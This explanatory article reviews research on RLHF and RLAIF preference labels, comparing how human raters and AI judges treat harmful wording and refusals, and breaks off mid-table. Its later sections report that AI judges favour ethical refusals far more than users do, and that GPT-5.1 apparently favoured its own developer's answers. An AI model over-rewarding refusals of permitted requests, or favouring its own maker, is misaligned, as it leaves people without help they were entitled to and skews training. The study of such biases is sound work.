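# When AI judges and human raters disagree about harmful wording

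## Preference labels, AI judges and the meaning of "harmful wording"

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between answers. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and many thousands of these choices steer how the model writes. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another language model makes the choices instead. Developers use both methods to make chat models helpful and harmless. A harmless model's answers should neither cause harm nor assist it.

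People and AI models sometimes choose different answers, and they seem to treat rude or alarming words differently. In *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) found such words more often in the rejected answers when people labelled the data, but mostly in the chosen answers when GPT-4 did. To understand why, it helps to know what a preference label is and what a word count can and cannot detect.

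### One preference pair, from prompt to trained model

Suppose a user writes, "My landlord won't return my deposit. What can I do?" Answer A lists two steps, writing a formal letter and then going to small claims court. Answer B lists the same steps but opens with "What a shitty thing to do." A human rater picks A. The prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice make up a preference pair, in which A is the "chosen" answer and B the "rejected" one.

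A preference label carries very little information. As Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, "chosen" means only that the answer beat the alternative. Both answers may be correct, or both wrong. Some labelling tools let raters grade the strength of their preference, for instance on an eight-point scale, but developers usually reduce the grade to chosen or rejected before training. A rater who found the rejected answer slightly unprofessional and a rater who was disgusted by it then produce the same data. The label also doesn't record the reason for the preference. The rater might have disliked the swearing in the rejected answer, or just found the chosen one easier to read.

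The developer next trains a reward model on the pairs. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer, which turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, the reward. The Bradley–Terry formula connects rewards to labels:

P(A chosen over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. The probability that a labeller picks A depends only on the difference between A's reward and B's. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, about 73% when A's is one point higher, and about 95% when A's is three points higher. Adding ten points to both rewards does not change this probability, so a reward is meaningful only in comparison with another.

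Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives high probabilities to the labels in the data. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual label. This is about 0.13 if that probability was 88% and 2.12 if it was 12%, so the penalty is largest for confident mistakes. One pair about a landlord changes little, but if raters reject the swearing answer in many pairs, lowering the reward for swearing is an easy way to cut the penalty, whatever the raters' reasons were.

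In the last step, the chat model writes new answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm also applies a penalty that keeps the chat model close to a reference copy (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*). Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the chat model directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimization, in which the labels matter just as much.

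### Where the AI judge comes in

Basic RLAIF changes only the labelling step. A developer writes a prompt containing instructions (the rubric), the user's question and the two answers, and a language model (the AI judge) returns a verdict. Lambert reprints a well-known example of a rubric from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. Under this rubric, the judge should consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and ignore the length and order of the answers. The rubric does not mention harm or bad language.

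A judge need not compare answers at all. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, distinguish judges that rate one item at a time from those that compare two or rank a whole list. The difference shows in how two much-used datasets came about, both of which Hauptvogel and colleagues analysed:

- **HH-RLHF**, from the AI company Anthropic, is human-labelled. Crowdworkers talked with a model, saw two replies at each turn and selected the more helpful and less harmful one, which yielded about 169,000 pairs.
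- **UltraFeedback** is AI-labelled. GPT-4 scored four answers to each of 64,000 prompts for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. For one version, researchers at Argilla averaged these scores, took the highest-scoring answer as "chosen" and drew the "rejected" one at random from the other three.

The Argilla version, then, builds each pair from the answers' separate scores, and nobody compared the two answers directly.

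AI labels are attractive mostly because they are cheaper. Lambert puts a human preference label at a dollar or more as of 2026, and an AI label at less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he describes human data as "high-noise and low-bias" and AI data as low-noise and high-bias. Different people's mistakes tend to cancel out over many pairs, but a single judge repeats its biases in every pair, so a bias about swear words would affect the whole dataset. Lambert does not think AI labels have fully replaced human ones, and some developers mix the two. The term RLAIF comes from Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which the judge chooses according to written principles.

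### Harmful wording and harmful content

Harmful wording means profanity, slurs, and terms for violence, sex, drugs or abuse, whatever their purpose in the text. Harmful content is text that causes or enables harm, such as by demeaning someone or helping with a crime. Either can occur without the other. In the examples below, X stands for an ethnic slur.

| Text | Harmful wording? | Harmful content? | Would a word list flag it? |
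|---|---|---|---|
| "Holy shit, you passed! Congratulations." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Certainly! To collect your aunt's pension yourself, just copy her signature onto the form." | No | Yes | No |
| "X is an old insult for Roma people, and many find it degrading." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Nobody wants you here, you X." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A word list is a fixed set of terms that a program counts in a text, ignoring context. The list classifies all four texts correctly for harmful wording but only the last one for harmful content, because it flags the congratulations and the explanation and misses the forgery. A longer list would not help much. Adding "signature", for example, would flag the forgery but also harmless texts that contain the word, such as letters from a bank.

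Researchers use such lists anyway, because they are easy to use and anyone can repeat the count. Hauptvogel and colleagues collected three from the internet: "offensive" words, of the sort websites use to moderate users' posts; "harmful" words; and a large list of "bad" words, mainly obscene or vulgar ones. Developers have also used lists to clean the text used in the first stage of training language models. One lexicon, from the image company Shutterstock, flags any sentence that contains a listed word. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied it to samples of web pages and found that it removed 4.2% of the sentences that mentioned Western women but 2.3% of those that mentioned Western men. So even a mechanical count can affect some subjects more than others. New lists keep appearing. For *HALTT* (2026), a lexicon of hate terms, a language model sorted candidate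 words one at a time, with no surrounding sentence.

The quoted slur illustrates what philosophers call the use–mention distinction. Using a word means saying something with it, while mentioning it means talking about the word or reporting that someone else said it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, studied 1,826 pairs of a hateful or false statement and a reply that countered it. The longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.44 words, so people who rebut a statement tend to repeat part of it. Online, they often leave out the quotation marks. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech, though GPT-4 is now several generations old.

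Some people would dispute the "No" beside the congratulations. *BingoGuard* (2025), which grades content by risk, has four levels for profanity, from educational discussion of bad language at the bottom to abusive or discriminatory language at the top. It puts ordinary swear words at level two, as content that "poses a risk of harm to users", and makes no exception for friendly ones. A labeller who marks down the congratulations under a rubric like that is following instructions. Separating wording from content is useful for analysis, but not all labellers have been told to do it.

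Separating harmful wording from actual harm in data also takes work. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) describes an attempt to build pairs of harmful and harmless requests in which no single word gave away the label. A program kept a running count of words that appeared in only one request of a pair. Once a word had appeared on one side in 30 more pairs than on the other, the program listed it as needed on the other side. A further check rejected harmful requests that contained giveaways such as "hack", "steal" or "scam". Ordinary preference data has no such safeguards, so a word and the harm it usually accompanies tend to appear together.

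### How to tell whether two labellers agree

Percent agreement is the share of texts to which two labellers give the same label. It is misleading when one label is much more common than the other, as it often is in safety data.

Take 100 texts. A human rater calls 90 of them harmless and 10 harmful, and so does an AI judge, but they do not pick the same ten:

| | Judge: harmful | Judge: harmless |
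|---|---|---|
| **Rater: harmful** | 2 | 8 |
| **Rater: harmless** | 8 | 82 |

They agree on 84 texts out of 100, which sounds respectable. Yet of the ten texts that the rater found harmful, the judge found two. Cohen's kappa brings this out by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would give. In the notation of *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, the formula is:

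κ = (Po − Pe)/(1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, here 0.84. Pe is the agreement expected if each labeller had assigned the same number of each label at random. Each labeller called 90% of the texts harmless, so both would say "harmless" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and "harmful" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which makes Pe 0.82. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.02/0.18, or about 0.11, meaning the labellers achieved roughly a ninth of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance; negative values are possible. If each labeller had called half the texts harmful, the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68.

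A judge that called every text harmless would score even higher on raw agreement, at 90%, but its kappa would be zero. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) warns of the same problem in safety evaluation, where always guessing the majority label can earn a high score.

Real judges produce figures almost this extreme. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) showed six AI judges the same answers in English and in five translations, and checked whether each judge's verdicts stayed the same. One question was whether the answer was a refusal. On a set of requests that included financial advice, the judge Command-A gave matching verdicts 99.89% of the time, but its score on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, was 0.00. Hardly any of those answers were refusals, so nearly all the matches could be expected by chance.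 On requests about violence and crime, where refusals were common, the judge Llama gave matching verdicts slightly less often, 99.35% of the time, but its alpha was 0.99.

*Balanced Accuracy* objects that kappa can fall towards zero when one label is rare, even for a judge that does well on the rare label, and that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the right answers are known. The first objection is a good reason to look at both numbers. The second seems weaker for harmful wording, because nobody knows the right answers. Human labels are usually used in their place, and Chehbouni and colleagues stress that people disagree about subjective matters such as hate speech for reasons worth knowing.

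Neither percent agreement nor kappa shows the direction of a disagreement. Imagine a judge that flags all ten of the rater's harmful texts and sixteen more. Percent agreement is again 84%, and kappa rises to 0.48, but now every disagreement is over a text that the judge flagged and the rater did not. If most human raters would agree with this one, the judge is over-flagging, which means calling texts harmful when most people do not. Finding out whether AI judges are stricter or laxer than people requires looking at the separate cells of the table.

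### Three candidate explanations

If an AI judge does favour answers with harmful wording more than human raters do, there are at least three possible explanations, and they could all be true.

First, the judge's rubric rewards qualities such as helpfulness and honesty but gives the judge no reason to lower an answer's score for its language or harmfulness.

Another problem is hidden causes. An answer's topic or length, for example, can affect both its wording and its label, so the wording seems to affect the label when it may not.

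The last is content neglect, in which the judge labels by form, length or tone and passes over the harmful content itself.

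## Harmful words in human-labelled and AI-labelled preference data

The idea that AI judges favour harmful wording comes mostly from one table of word counts that Hauptvogel and colleagues published in October 2024. The result is now historical, because the AI judge was the 2023 version of GPT-4 and the answers it judged came from models of the same period.

Hauptvogel and colleagues wanted to know whether simple rules could replace some of the expensive labels in preference data, an approach called weak supervision. They took a small labelled part of each dataset, usually a tenth, and looked for features that differed between chosen and rejected answers, including length, reading ease, tone and the number of listed words. They turned useful features into rules, such as "prefer the longer answer". They then deleted the labels from most of the remaining data and used a program called Snorkel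 to combine the rules' outputs into new labels. They counted words mainly to find these rules rather than to study harmful wording, which may be why they give no significance tests for the counts, although they do for length and the other numerical features.

### The four datasets

People labelled two of the datasets and GPT-4 labelled the other two.

| Dataset | Prompts | Answers | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
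| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers' own conversations with a model | Two replies from language models at each turn | The crowdworkers picked the more helpful and less harmful reply |
| MT-Bench | Fixed questions in eight areas | Six models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | Mostly graduate students with relevant expertise |
| UltraFeedback, first version | About 64,000 prompts from six existing collections | Four models per prompt, from a pool of 17 | GPT-4's overall score for each answer |
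| UltraFeedback, recalculated version | The same | The same | The mean of GPT-4's four ratings for each answer |

MT-Bench, best known as a test with an AI judge, also has a dataset of about 3,300 human verdicts on models' answers, collected to see how well GPT-4's judgments matched people's. The questions cover reasoning, roleplay, maths, coding, writing, the humanities, science and extracting information from text, so few of them are likely to elicit harmful wording.

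The two UltraFeedback versions need more explanation because they contain the same judge's opinions of the same answers. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways in which GPT-4 rated every answer. In one, it saw all four answers to a prompt together and scored each one from 1 to 5 on each of the four qualities in its rubric, with reasons. In the other, it saw a single answer, wrote a critique of it and gave it an overall score.

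The first version uses the overall scores. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) made it to train a small chat model called Zephyr, and they state in *Zephyr* that they did not consider safety. For each prompt, they labelled the highest-scoring answer "chosen" and picked the "rejected" one at random from the other three, because always taking the worst answer would have made the pairs less varied and too easy to learn from. They describe the chosen answer as the one with the highest mean score, but *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) and the data annotation company Argilla both describe it as the one with the highest overall score.

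Argilla made the recalculated version after finding that some of those scores were a perfect 10 even though the critique was scathing. It kept the random draw but chose the winner by the mean of the four separate ratings, which changed the chosen answer in about half of the pairs.

The fault cannot explain most of that, because Argilla traced it to about 2,000 examples, which could affect at most about 3% of the 64,000 prompts. Ties between the averages may account for some of the other changes. For the rest, GPT-4 must have put a different answer first when it scored four answers on four qualities than when it gave one answer an overall mark. So even when the judge and the answers stay the same, the "AI preference" being compared with a human one can depend on how the judge was asked to score.

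### The counts

Hauptvogel and colleagues counted the words on their three lists in the labelled part of each dataset. The shares and z values in this table are calculated from these counts.

| Dataset and labeller | Word list | In chosen answers | In rejected answers | Share in chosen | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (people) | Offensive | 139 | 221 | 39% | −4.3 |
| | "Bad" | 285 | 402 | 41% | −4.5 |
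| | Harmful | 616 | 779 | 44% | −4.4 |
| UltraFeedback, first version (GPT-4) | Offensive | 20 | 23 | 47% | −0.5 |
| | "Bad" | 82 | 75 | 52% | 0.6 |
| | Harmful | 235 | 200 | 54% | 1.7 |
| UltraFeedback, recalculated (GPT-4) | Offensive | 41 | 38 | 52% | 0.3 |
| | "Bad" | 101 | 70 | 59% | 2.4 |
| | Harmful | 317 | 238 | 57% | 3.4 |
| MT-Bench (people) | Offensive | 0 | 5 | 0% | −2.2 |
| | "Bad" | 9 | 3 | 75% | 1.7 |
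| | Harmful | 17 | 9 | 65% | 1.6 |

In HH-RLHF, offensive, harmful and "bad" words are all more common in rejected answers. Hauptvogel and colleagues write that "the trend is reversed" in the AI-labelled data, with all three more common in chosen answers. That is true of the recalculated version, but in the first version offensive words are still more common in rejected answers, where they appear 23 times, than in chosen ones, where they appear 20 times.

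Harmful words are also rare. The part of the first UltraFeedback version that Hauptvogel and colleagues examined has 435 of them in 4,828 answers, fewer than one per ten answers. It is hard to know what "harmful" covers, because they cite public sources for the offensive and "bad" lists but none for the harmful list, which gave more matches than the other two combined in every dataset.

### Could the gaps be chance?

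Suppose that the labels had nothing to do with the words. Each listed word would then be as likely to turn up in a chosen answer as in a rejected one, like a coin toss. With C words in chosen answers and R in rejected ones, the usual test is:

z = (C − R)/√(C + R)

For harmful words in HH-RLHF this gives (616 − 779)/√1,395, or about −4.4. Independent coin tosses produce a z beyond 1.96 in either direction only about one time in twenty, and one beyond 4 almost never, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the pattern in HH-RLHF. In the AI-labelled data, only two of the six counts give a z beyond 1.96, and both are in the recalculated version. The first version alone is weak evidence that GPT-4 favoured harmful words. The formula is too rough for the five offensive words in MT-Bench, but by exact calculation all five would fall on the same side by chance about 6% of the time.

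These figures probably overstate the significance, because the words in an answer are not independent coin tosses. If "gun" is on the list, an answer about gun safety might contain it eight times, and a single label puts all eight on the same side. If the listed words always came in groups of four, there would be only a quarter as many independent tosses, and every z would be half as large. The 3.4 for the recalculated version would become 1.7, which is no longer significant, and the −4.4 for HH-RLHF would become −2.2. Repetition is also more likely in UltraFeedback because its answers are longer. Cui and colleagues measured an average of 305 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, compared with 95 in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data.

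Pairing the answers has the opposite effect. Two answers to a question about guns will probably both mention guns, and words that occur equally often in both cannot create a gap, whichever answer wins. The formula still treats these words as coin tosses, so it overestimates the random variation.

A better test would keep the pairs intact and randomly swap the "chosen" and "rejected" labels within them. It would repeat this thousands of times and record how often the gap was at least as large as the real one. This requires the word counts for every pair, not just the totals.

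### The keyword rules

Hauptvogel and colleagues avoided this problem for HH-RLHF by turning each word list into a rule. The rule counts the listed words in each answer and votes for the answer with fewer, or abstains if the counts are equal. Each pair therefore counts once, however often a word is repeated in it.

The table below gives each rule's coverage (the share of pairs on which it voted) and accuracy (the share of those votes that matched the human label). The length rule is there for comparison.

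| Rule | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer offensive words | 1.3% | 60.0% |
| Fewer harmful words | 4.4% | 57.8% |
| Fewer "bad" words | 1.9% | 57.3% |
| Longer answer | 88.5% | 52.4% |

A tenth of HH-RLHF is about 16,900 pairs, so the harmful-word rule applied to roughly 750 of them and was right in about 430. By chance, it would have been right in about 375. The z for this difference is about 4.2, close to the figure from the raw counts. For offensive words, z falls from 4.3 to about 3.0, and for "bad" words from 4.5 to about 2.6, so repetition had inflated those two. All three still pass the usual significance threshold, which indicates that the human raters of HH-RLHF did tend to reject the answer with more of these words.

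The tendency was mild, though. Even the offensive-word rule was wrong 40% of the time, when people chose the answer with more offensive words. The word rules also seldom apply. In 10,000 pairs, the harmful-word rule would apply to 442 and predict about 34 more of them correctly than random guessing would. The length rule is much less accurate, but it would gain about 209 correct predictions over guessing because it applies to nearly every pair.

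Hauptvogel and colleagues wrote no keyword rules for the other three datasets. For at least most of the word lists, such rules would have had to favour the answer with more harmful words. The researchers noted that these words were rare, doubted that the pattern would hold in new data, and preferred not to reward negative words anyway.

The last reason may have mattered most. They kept a reading-ease rule for the first UltraFeedback version even though the difference it was based on was not significant (p = 0.11), arguing that Snorkel can cope with weak rules. Leaving out a rule that rewards obscenities is sensible if the aim is to train a chat model. But it means the AI-labelled data has no pair-by-pair figures like those for HH-RLHF, so the only evidence for the reversal is the raw totals.

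### People against GPT-4, or one dataset against another?

The evidence that the datasets differ is stronger than the evidence for a reversal. Chosen answers contain 44% of the harmful words in HH-RLHF, 54% in the first UltraFeedback version and 57% in the recalculated one. Comparing HH-RLHF with these two versions gives z-scores of about 3.6 and 5.2, respectively, so even a fair amount of repetition would leave a difference. Something made harmful words count less against an answer in UltraFeedback than in HH-RLHF.

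Differences other than the labeller could explain this. The datasets also differ in their prompts, in the models that answered and in what the labellers had to reward, since the crowdworkers had to consider harm and GPT-4's four ratings did not mention it. Prompts alone could produce the pattern. For example, a crowdworker might goad a model into an argument and get one reply that contains an insult and another that stays polite. The polite reply wins, so the insult is counted among the rejected answers. Someone else might ask for a history of the Thirty Years' War. If one answer describes the massacres and the famine and the other is three vague sentences, the detailed answer wins and "massacre" is counted among the chosen answers. Even if a person and GPT-4 agreed on both pairs, datasets with different mixes of these prompts could have opposite totals. Chosen answers are also longer on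 average in all four datasets, so they have more room for listed words.

The totals don't show which kind of case was typical. Hauptvogel and colleagues measured tone with a program that scores words as positive or negative. Chosen answers were on average more positive than rejected ones in all four datasets, though the difference was not significant in the first UltraFeedback version. GPT-4 evidently did not prefer hostile answers in general. But each average covers thousands of answers, so it is weak evidence about the few hundred that contain listed words.

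MT-Bench does not fit the view that people reject harmful words and AI judges prefer them. People labelled it, but "bad" and harmful words lean towards the chosen answers, by wider margins than in either AI-labelled set. Only the five offensive words lean towards the rejected answers. The count is just 43 words in total, so one or two unusual answers could have decided the result, and it does not show that the graduate students who labelled the data like vulgarity. Still, it does not support a simple split between people and machines. Hauptvogel and colleagues also contrast HH-RLHF with "the other datasets", which include MT-Bench.

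The two UltraFeedback versions use the same AI judge, but the share of "bad" words in chosen answers is 52% in one and 59% in the other. The shares for harmful words are closer, at 54% and 57%. Differences of this size could easily be chance (z is about 1.2 and 1.0), particularly if the two samples contain different prompts. If they are real, the way a developer turns scores into pairs also affects these shares.

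To isolate the effect of the labeller, researchers would have to give the same answers to both people and an AI judge. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *SEAL*, using 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo marked each text as helpful or not and as harmless or not, and they inferred from the marks which answer it would have preferred. They compared these preferences with the human labels and with a reward model's scores before and after it was trained on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label in 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with that label both times, but in only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with it both times. People and an AI labeller can therefore disagree about identical answers, but these agreement rates don't show whether swearing or slurs contributed to the disagreement.

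### Other measurements

Several groups have examined HH-RLHF with better tools than a word list, with similar results. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, ran about 100,000 pairs through Perspective API, a commercial program that scores the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1. Chosen answers averaged 0.13 and rejected ones 0.18. About 5.7% of chosen answers scored above 0.5, compared with 8.6% of rejected ones.

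Revel and colleagues studied what their reward model had learned from the human labels. GPT-4 Turbo marked 19 features, including sexually explicit content, and the researchers used a regression to estimate how much each feature raised or lowered the reward. After training on HH-RLHF, the reward model penalised sexually explicit content more heavily than before. However, the marks may reflect GPT-4 Turbo's own criteria for what is explicit.

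In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave reward models four extra signals about each answer in HH-RLHF, including a toxicity score. Each signal had a weak effect by itself, but combinations influenced which answers the models preferred. They also found that context and supportive framing influenced the verdicts of reward models trained on this data more than isolated keywords did. This is consistent with the modest accuracy of the keyword rules.

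Newer human-labelled data may not be much use for repeating the count. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset with three to five human raters per pair, filtered out tasks with profanity or harmful content before the rating began. Few listed words can be left in it, and those are probably there for innocent reasons.

Nobody seems to have repeated the count for AI-labelled data. The closest study is *Helpful or Safe?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, which re-scored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with three automatic scorers. Two general-purpose reward models ranked the answers as the labels did in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs. A scorer trained on separate safety data did so in only 45.2%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance (p = 0.033), which means it rated the rejected answer as safer in a little over half of the pairs.

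This result is consistent with the word counts and does not rely on word lists, but the effect is small. The safety scorer matched the labels on 226 of the 500 pairs, only 24 fewer than expected by chance. It is also unclear what a safety scorer measures when both answers are about spreadsheets. Its scores might depend on the same alarming words that the lists count, and then the two findings would not be independent. Since no person labelled these pairs, the study cannot show whether human raters would have chosen differently from GPT-4.

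## How users, paid raters and AI judges choose between refusing and answering

In the word counts, GPT-4 seemed slightly more tolerant of harmful words than Anthropic's crowdworkers. But studies of refusals found that when one answer in a pair declines a request on ethical grounds, AI judges choose it more often than people do. These studies are better evidence about the labellers than the word counts are, because people and AI judges labelled the same answers to the same prompts.

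A labeller who prefers refusals will put more words from an obscenity list among the rejected answers, even if they have no opinion about the words themselves. When a user asks for an obscene story, an answer that complies will probably contain some of these words, and a refusal probably won't.

### Arena voters against GPT-4o and Llama 3

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, is a website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one of them or call a tie. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, took 49,938 of these comparisons, each with a single prompt, and had two AI judges, GPT-4o and Meta's open model Llama 3 70B, vote on the same pairs. Both judges received the MT-Bench instructions, which do not mention harm.

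For an earlier study, Pasch had labelled 3,500 Arena answers by hand and trained a small language model to sort the rest, which it did with 88% accuracy. The categories include ethical refusals, where the model declines because the request is harmful, illegal or immoral, and technical refusals, where it declines because it can't do the task, for instance because it has no access to today's news. Answers that give a warning but then help have their own categories. The data contains about 2,700 ethical and 3,200 technical refusals among nearly 100,000 answers.

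The last column of this table is calculated from the others.

| Answer | Labeller | Won | Lost | Tied | Won, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | Users | 36% | 33% | 31% | 52% |
| | GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 9% | 51% |
| | Llama 3 | 50% | 47% | 3% | 52% |
| Ethical refusal | Users | 8% | 51% | 41% | 14% |
| | GPT-4o | 31% | 50% | 19% | 38% |
| | Llama 3 | 27% | 58% | 15% | 32% |
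| Technical refusal | Users | 16% | 46% | 39% | 26% |
| | GPT-4o | 27% | 59% | 14% | 31% |
| | Llama 3 | 24% | 66% | 9% | 27% |

Users voted for an ethical refusal 8% of the time, compared with 31% for GPT-4o and 27% for Llama 3. Part of this gap arises because users generally call many ties and the judges call few. Excluding ties still leaves a large gap, at 14% for users, 38% for GPT-4o and 32% for Llama 3. On technical refusals, all three are within about five points of each other, so a general preference for refusals does not explain the judges' votes.

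When both models refuse, a user will probably call it a tie, but a judge that avoids ties has to pick a winner, so one refusal wins and the judge's figure moves towards 50%. Pasch's regression accounts for this by controlling for how the other model responded, as well as for the answers' length and similarity to the prompt. In the regression, refusing on ethical grounds lowers an answer's chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama 3. Technical refusals lower it by 20, 20 and 29 points respectively.

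Users therefore penalise ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both judges do the opposite. This reversal is the most convincing part of the result because it comes from comparing each labeller's treatment of the two kinds of refusal, so a general habit such as avoiding ties can't easily explain it.

The disagreement also seems to be about whether the model helps at all. Answers that gave an ethical warning and then complied did about as well with users as ordinary answers, and in the regression none of the three labellers penalised them more than modestly.

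People and AI models differ in how much they like refusals, but they seem to agree on what a refusal is. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which sorts refusals by how models word and justify them, compared an AI judge's labels with labels that two people had agreed on. The AI judge matched them on what the answer did in 95 of 100 cases (κ = 0.86), and on the reason given for not complying in 72 of 77 (also κ = 0.86).

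Pasch calls the gap a "moderation bias" and suspects that safety training causes it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a model trained this way may favour refusals when it judges other models' answers. The study cannot test this because its data cover only the judges' votes, not their training.

### An earlier judge and three later ones

GPT-4-Turbo, released in late 2023, already differed from Arena users in the same direction. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) analysed about 5,200 pairs of Arena answers, 400 of them to unsafe requests. They scored every answer on 29 properties, such as "harmless", "polite" and "admit limits", using GPT-4-Turbo for nearly all of the ratings. They then used a regression to estimate how likely an answer was to win if it was better on one property and equal on the rest.

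On unsafe requests, "harmless" and "admit limits" were among the three properties that users liked least. The AI judge, GPT-4-Turbo, put more weight on harmlessness than users did, but even on unsafe requests its top three properties were avoiding severe errors, correcting the user's mistakes and sounding authoritative. For advice, everyday tasks and factual questions, harmlessness was among its bottom three. This is probably because answers averaged 2.90 out of 3 for harmlessness and so seldom differed on it, rather than because the judge favoured harmful advice.

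The harmlessness ratings are somewhat circular because they came from GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the judges under study. Members of the team checked a sample of 100 ratings and agreed with 94.

Li and colleagues also have some evidence against Pasch's explanation. They compared ten models that had only learned to predict text with the chat versions developers made from them. If safety training made models prefer refusals, the chat versions' preferences should have differed noticeably. In nine of the ten cases the preferences barely changed, with average correlations between 0.84 and 0.96. However, each correlation covers all 29 properties, so a change in the preference for harmlessness alone would barely affect it. The result therefore makes Pasch's explanation only a little less likely.

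Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, tested three judges from late 2025, all old now: GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. They collected 27,734 human-labelled pairs from three datasets and left out prompts with an objectively correct answer, where labellers would mainly care whether the answer was right.

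Pasch and Li's team chose in advance what to look for, whereas Wedgwood and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find the differences between answers automatically. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The autoencoder then learns to rebuild the difference between two answers' lists from a small set of features, using only a few for each pair. Each feature therefore tends to capture a recurring kind of difference, such as complying rather than refusing, so people can name it.

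GPT-5.1 wrote a description of each feature after reading the five pairs in which that feature was strongest. GPT-5 mini then checked each description against 100 further pairs, and 18 of the 32 features passed.

To measure how much a feature matters to a labeller, the researchers fitted this model:

P(first answer wins) = σ(α + βD + γx)

D is 1 if the first answer has more of the feature and 0 if the second does. The difference in length is x, and σ turns the sum into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The win-rate difference is the average of:

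σ(α + β + γx) − σ(α + γx)

The win-rate difference is how much the first answer's chance of winning rises when it, rather than the second answer, has the feature, with length held constant. For example, if the answer that complies wins 55% of the time, the first answer wins 55% of the time when it complies and 45% when the other one does, a difference of 10 points. Each point of win-rate difference therefore corresponds to about half a point in the share of pairs won by the answer with the feature.

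One feature was described as fulfilling inappropriate or harmful requests instead of refusing them. On this feature, the win-rate differences of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were about six points below people's. If people chose the complying answer in 55% of such pairs, these two judges would choose it in about 52%. On another feature, which concerned requests that were only "potentially sensitive", Claude's win-rate difference was about four points below people's, while those of GPT-5.1 and Gemini were close to people's. Claude was also the only judge that marked down answers for taking a personal stance without mentioning the limitations of AI.

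These gaps are far smaller than the one in Pasch's study, where GPT-4o chose ethical refusals in 38% of the untied pairs and users chose them in 14%. But the two studies measured different things, so the smaller gaps don't show that judges have moved closer to people. The clearest difference is that Wedgwood and colleagues mixed Arena votes with labels from two other groups of people. Their features also respond to mild differences between answers, not just to outright refusals, which would make the gaps smaller.

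The feature descriptions should also be treated with some caution. GPT-5.1, one of the three judges, described one feature as being about "harmful" requests and another as being about "sensitive" ones. People might have drawn the line between the two elsewhere.

Overall, the judges agreed with the human labels on 70.0% (GPT-5.1), 68.0% (Claude) and 70.5% (Gemini) of pairs. They agreed with one another more often, on about 82% of pairs. Claude also picked the second answer 61% of the time. The order was random, so this can't in itself favour refusals, but it adds noise to Claude's labels.

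A disagreement over refusals can also look like bias towards the AI judge's own developer. GPT-5.1 chose answers from OpenAI's models 12 points more often than people did. In about a quarter of the cases where it chose the OpenAI answer and people did not, the harmful-request feature was active. Wedgwood and colleagues think this explains some of the apparent favouritism.

GPT-5.1's choices were also cautious about advice. On posts from a Reddit forum for legal questions, one feature contrasted comments that clarified the facts or explained formal procedures with comments that suggested surveillance equipment or lawsuits. GPT-5.1's win-rate difference in favour of the first kind was about 16 points higher than Reddit users'. But its choices matched Reddit's votes in about 30% of pairs, well below the 50% expected by chance. Reddit users may vote on quite different grounds from an AI judge,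 for example by favouring short, informal comments.

### Different groups of people, different preferences

The "human" figure in these comparisons depends heavily on who the humans were. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) developed the method that Wedgwood's team later applied to AI judges. They trained a separate autoencoder on each of seven preference datasets, so the results show what each group of labellers liked and disliked.

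The table gives some of their results for three groups. PRISM is a dataset of conversations between participants and 21 models, often about contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. The last column shows each win-rate difference as a rough share of pairs won, assuming answers of equal length.

| Labellers | What the answer does | Win-rate difference | Pairs won |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena users | Refuses the request | −31 | 35% |
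| | Avoids sexual or intimate content | −14 | 43% |
| HH-RLHF crowdworkers | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 | 43% |
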